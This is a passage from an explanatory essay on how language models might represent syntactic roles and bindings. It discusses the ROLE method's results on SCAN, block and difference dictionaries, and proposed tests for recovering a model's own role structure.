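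The block design lacks a shared vocabulary for those positions. In the worked example, cats contributes (2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) as a subject and (2, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0) as an object. If we choose matching axes for the two blocks, we can describe both contributions by the same position, (2, 1). But a block dictionary could also rotate the object block's axes by a quarter turn, which would put cats at (−1, 2) there. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) explains that its method selects a subspace but not particular axes inside it. The dictionary would therefore not show that the same word occurs in both blocks.

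One could look for the missing connection after training by finding a rotation that matches subject positions to object positions for some words, then checking whether it predicts the positions of other words. If it did, the result would be much closer to F and R than a collection of blocks is.

### Learning the roles

Analysing ordinary text would require a method that discovers the roles. Soulos and colleagues built one, called ROLE, and applied it to a recurrent network trained on SCAN, an artificial language of commands. The network turns "jump opposite left", for example, into the actions turn left, turn left, jump. It got 98.5 per cent of the test commands exactly right.

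ROLE assigns each word in a command a weighted mixture of up to 50 roles, with a penalty that favours a single role per word. It learns the role vectors, word vectors and assignments together, so that the TPR matches the network's own vector for the command. Soulos and colleagues then gave the TPR to the part of the network that produces the actions. The table shows how often the output was completely correct with different kinds of roles.

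| Roles | Correct outputs |
|---|---|
| Learned, with mixtures allowed | 94.8% |
| Learned, then refitted with one role per word | 92.4% |
| Neighbouring words | 44.0% |
| Position from both ends | 10.7% |
| Position in a tree | 4.3% |
| The same role for every word | 4.5% |

The learned roles could also be interpreted. Soulos and colleagues wrote rules that predicted them exactly for 98.7 per cent of the test commands. One role occurred only with the word "and". Others marked a word's position within a part of the command. In "run left twice after jump opposite right thrice", the words "twice" and "thrice" each end a part, but one has role 8 and the other role 46. These roles reflect grouping, but the scheme does not relate the end of one part to the end of the other. A recursive syntax would use one role for "last word" and another for "first part" or "second part".

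The researchers also edited the network's vectors by replacing one word at a time, for example "opposite" with "around". The network usually produced the correct new actions, even after several replacements in the same command. When replacing a word altered the roles of other words, the edit had to change those roles too. This is a warning sign, because a role that depends on other words can contain information about them. In the extreme case, one word's role could encode the rest of the command, and the fit would be excellent without any useful division into parts.

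ROLE had much less success with four older sentence encoders. For one, InferSent, ROLE's error was only about 7 per cent lower than that of a model with no arrangement. Soulos and colleagues did not apply ROLE to transformers because it needs a single vector for each input. McCoy and colleagues later studied the vectors at the full stop, which would meet that requirement.

ROLE also learns only the roles, which are half of what a syntax of features needs. Its fillers are the words of the text, and it assigns roles from the text, not from the activation vector. An SAE might supply fillers from the model itself, but the method would still have to infer the roles from the activations.

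Some later work builds roles into new networks instead of looking for them in existing ones. *Enriching Transformers with Structured Tensor-Product Representations for Abstractive Summarization* (2021) gives every layer of a transformer a dictionary of role vectors. Each token receives a weighted mixture of them, which the model multiplies entry by entry with the token's filler vector. This saves space, but because the order of multiplication doesn't matter, repeated multiplication would make some nested positions indistinguishable. *Attention-based Iterative Decomposition for Tensor Product Representation* (2024) reports that most earlier networks of this kind had trouble separating roles from fillers in unfamiliar data, and adds a module that refines the separation in several steps. Such networks make roles easier to find, but provide little evidence about whether an ordinary language model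 has them.

### Dictionaries of differences

Wattenberg and Viégas suggest training a dictionary on the differences between two tokens' vectors, rather than on the vectors of single tokens, to see whether it finds "relation features". The idea comes from work on grammatical trees in BERT, where the difference between two words' vectors seems to reflect the grammatical relation between them.

Suppose the vector for each word is the sum of a word vector, a role vector and a label for its clause. For the subject and verb of "cats chase dogs", the difference is then

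$$h_{\text{cats}} - h_{\text{chase}} = (f_{\text{cats}} - f_{\text{chase}}) + (r_{\text{subject}} - r_{\text{verb}})$$

Subtraction cancels the clause label because both words have it. The last term is the same for the subject and verb of any clause, so a dictionary could learn it as a feature. If the subject and verb came from different clauses, the difference between their clause labels would remain. Subtraction could therefore help with labels that change from text to text, which a dictionary of single tokens may not learn. It also preserves the direction of the relation, because swapping the words changes the sign of the difference but leaves a product unchanged.

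The method would be less useful if the model multiplied words by roles, because the role's contribution would then vary from word to word and subtraction would leave no constant term. Wattenberg and Viégas also discuss relations in which one token's vector is approximately a matrix times the other's plus a constant. Subtraction would reveal such a relation only if the matrix changed the vector very little. Another problem is that about nine tenths of the training data would come from unrelated pairs, since a sentence of 20 words has 190 pairs but only 19 grammatical links.

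### Tests for a proposed syntax

We can't decide between these proposals by reconstruction quality, since an ordinary SAE with enough features may reconstruct the vectors just as well. The table lists four tests that would separate them, with the results we would expect for each of four ways a model could represent a whole sentence in one vector.

| Test | Unordered features | Unrelated role-specific features | Candidate formula | Formula with reusable wholes |
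|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a word in a role it never had in the fit | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Swap the subject and the object | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Keep two clauses apart | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Predict a deeper level than any in the fit | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Most of the networks that McCoy and colleagues studied passed the test on unseen pairs. Zhang and McCoy report a similar result from an exploratory version of the test.

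The swap test should include passive sentences, so that "subject" and "first noun" are different roles. It should also measure the model's answers, which show whether the arrangement has the right meaning for the model. Zhang and McCoy did part of this with three language models. They used the text "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which should continue with "actor". Copying activations from a matching text about a linguist can change the answer to "linguist". They also calculated the same edits from a fitted TPR, without running the model on the linguist text. Across layers and tokens, the effects of the calculated edits correlated with those of the copied activations at 0.9998 or higher.

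However, these edits replace one noun with another in the same role, so unrelated role-specific vectors would also have worked. A more demanding test would combine the first two. Researchers could fit the formula without any sentence that has "linguist" as the object, then use it to swap "linguist" into that role. Neither a lookup table nor a simple list of words would supply the vector to add.

The test with two clauses should change one kind of link and leave the others alone. For example, an edit could swap only the subjects in "cats chase dogs and birds eat worms". The model should then answer that birds chase dogs and cats eat worms. A method that uses separate roles for the first and second clauses could pass this test, so a method fitted to sentences with two clauses should also be tested on sentences with three. To test depth, the method should be fitted to sentences with one and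 two levels of nesting, then predict the third level without new roles or matrices.

It would help to run these tests on vectors with a known structure before running them on a language model. Wattenberg and Viégas propose applying dictionary methods to artificial data built with various kinds of binding. If a method can't recover A from vectors built with the candidate formula, we learn little from its failure on a language model. The method should also fail on vectors made from unrelated pairs, as McCoy and colleagues' method did.

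### Structure that comes from the method

A method can pass many of these tests by supplying structure that the model doesn't use. For example, if a parser provides A, vectors calculated from the formula might lead to correct answers even where the model itself no longer represented who did what.

The model's errors can help show whether a method recovers the model's own arrangement or takes it from the text. In McCoy and colleagues' experiments, GPT-OSS got only 76 per cent of the syllogisms right, and the calculated vectors led to nearly the same accuracy, but this doesn't show that the same problems went wrong. If a method recovers the model's own arrangement, it should find the wrong arrangement when the model misreads a sentence, and the model's answer should follow from that arrangement. A method that always finds the right arrangement is probably taking it from the text.

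A fit can also succeed with more roles than the model distinguishes. To detect this, McCoy and colleagues suggest removing parts of a successful formula until its accuracy falls, although they did not do this. For instance, merging the roles for embedded and main subjects would show whether distinguishing them improves accuracy.

Finally, to rule out dormant pathways and unused bindings, researchers would need to disturb the proposed binding during an ordinary run and check that the model makes the specific error the syntax predicts. For example, weakening the binding between cats and the subject role should make the model less reliable at identifying which animal is chasing, but it should still identify cats, dogs and a chase in the sentence.
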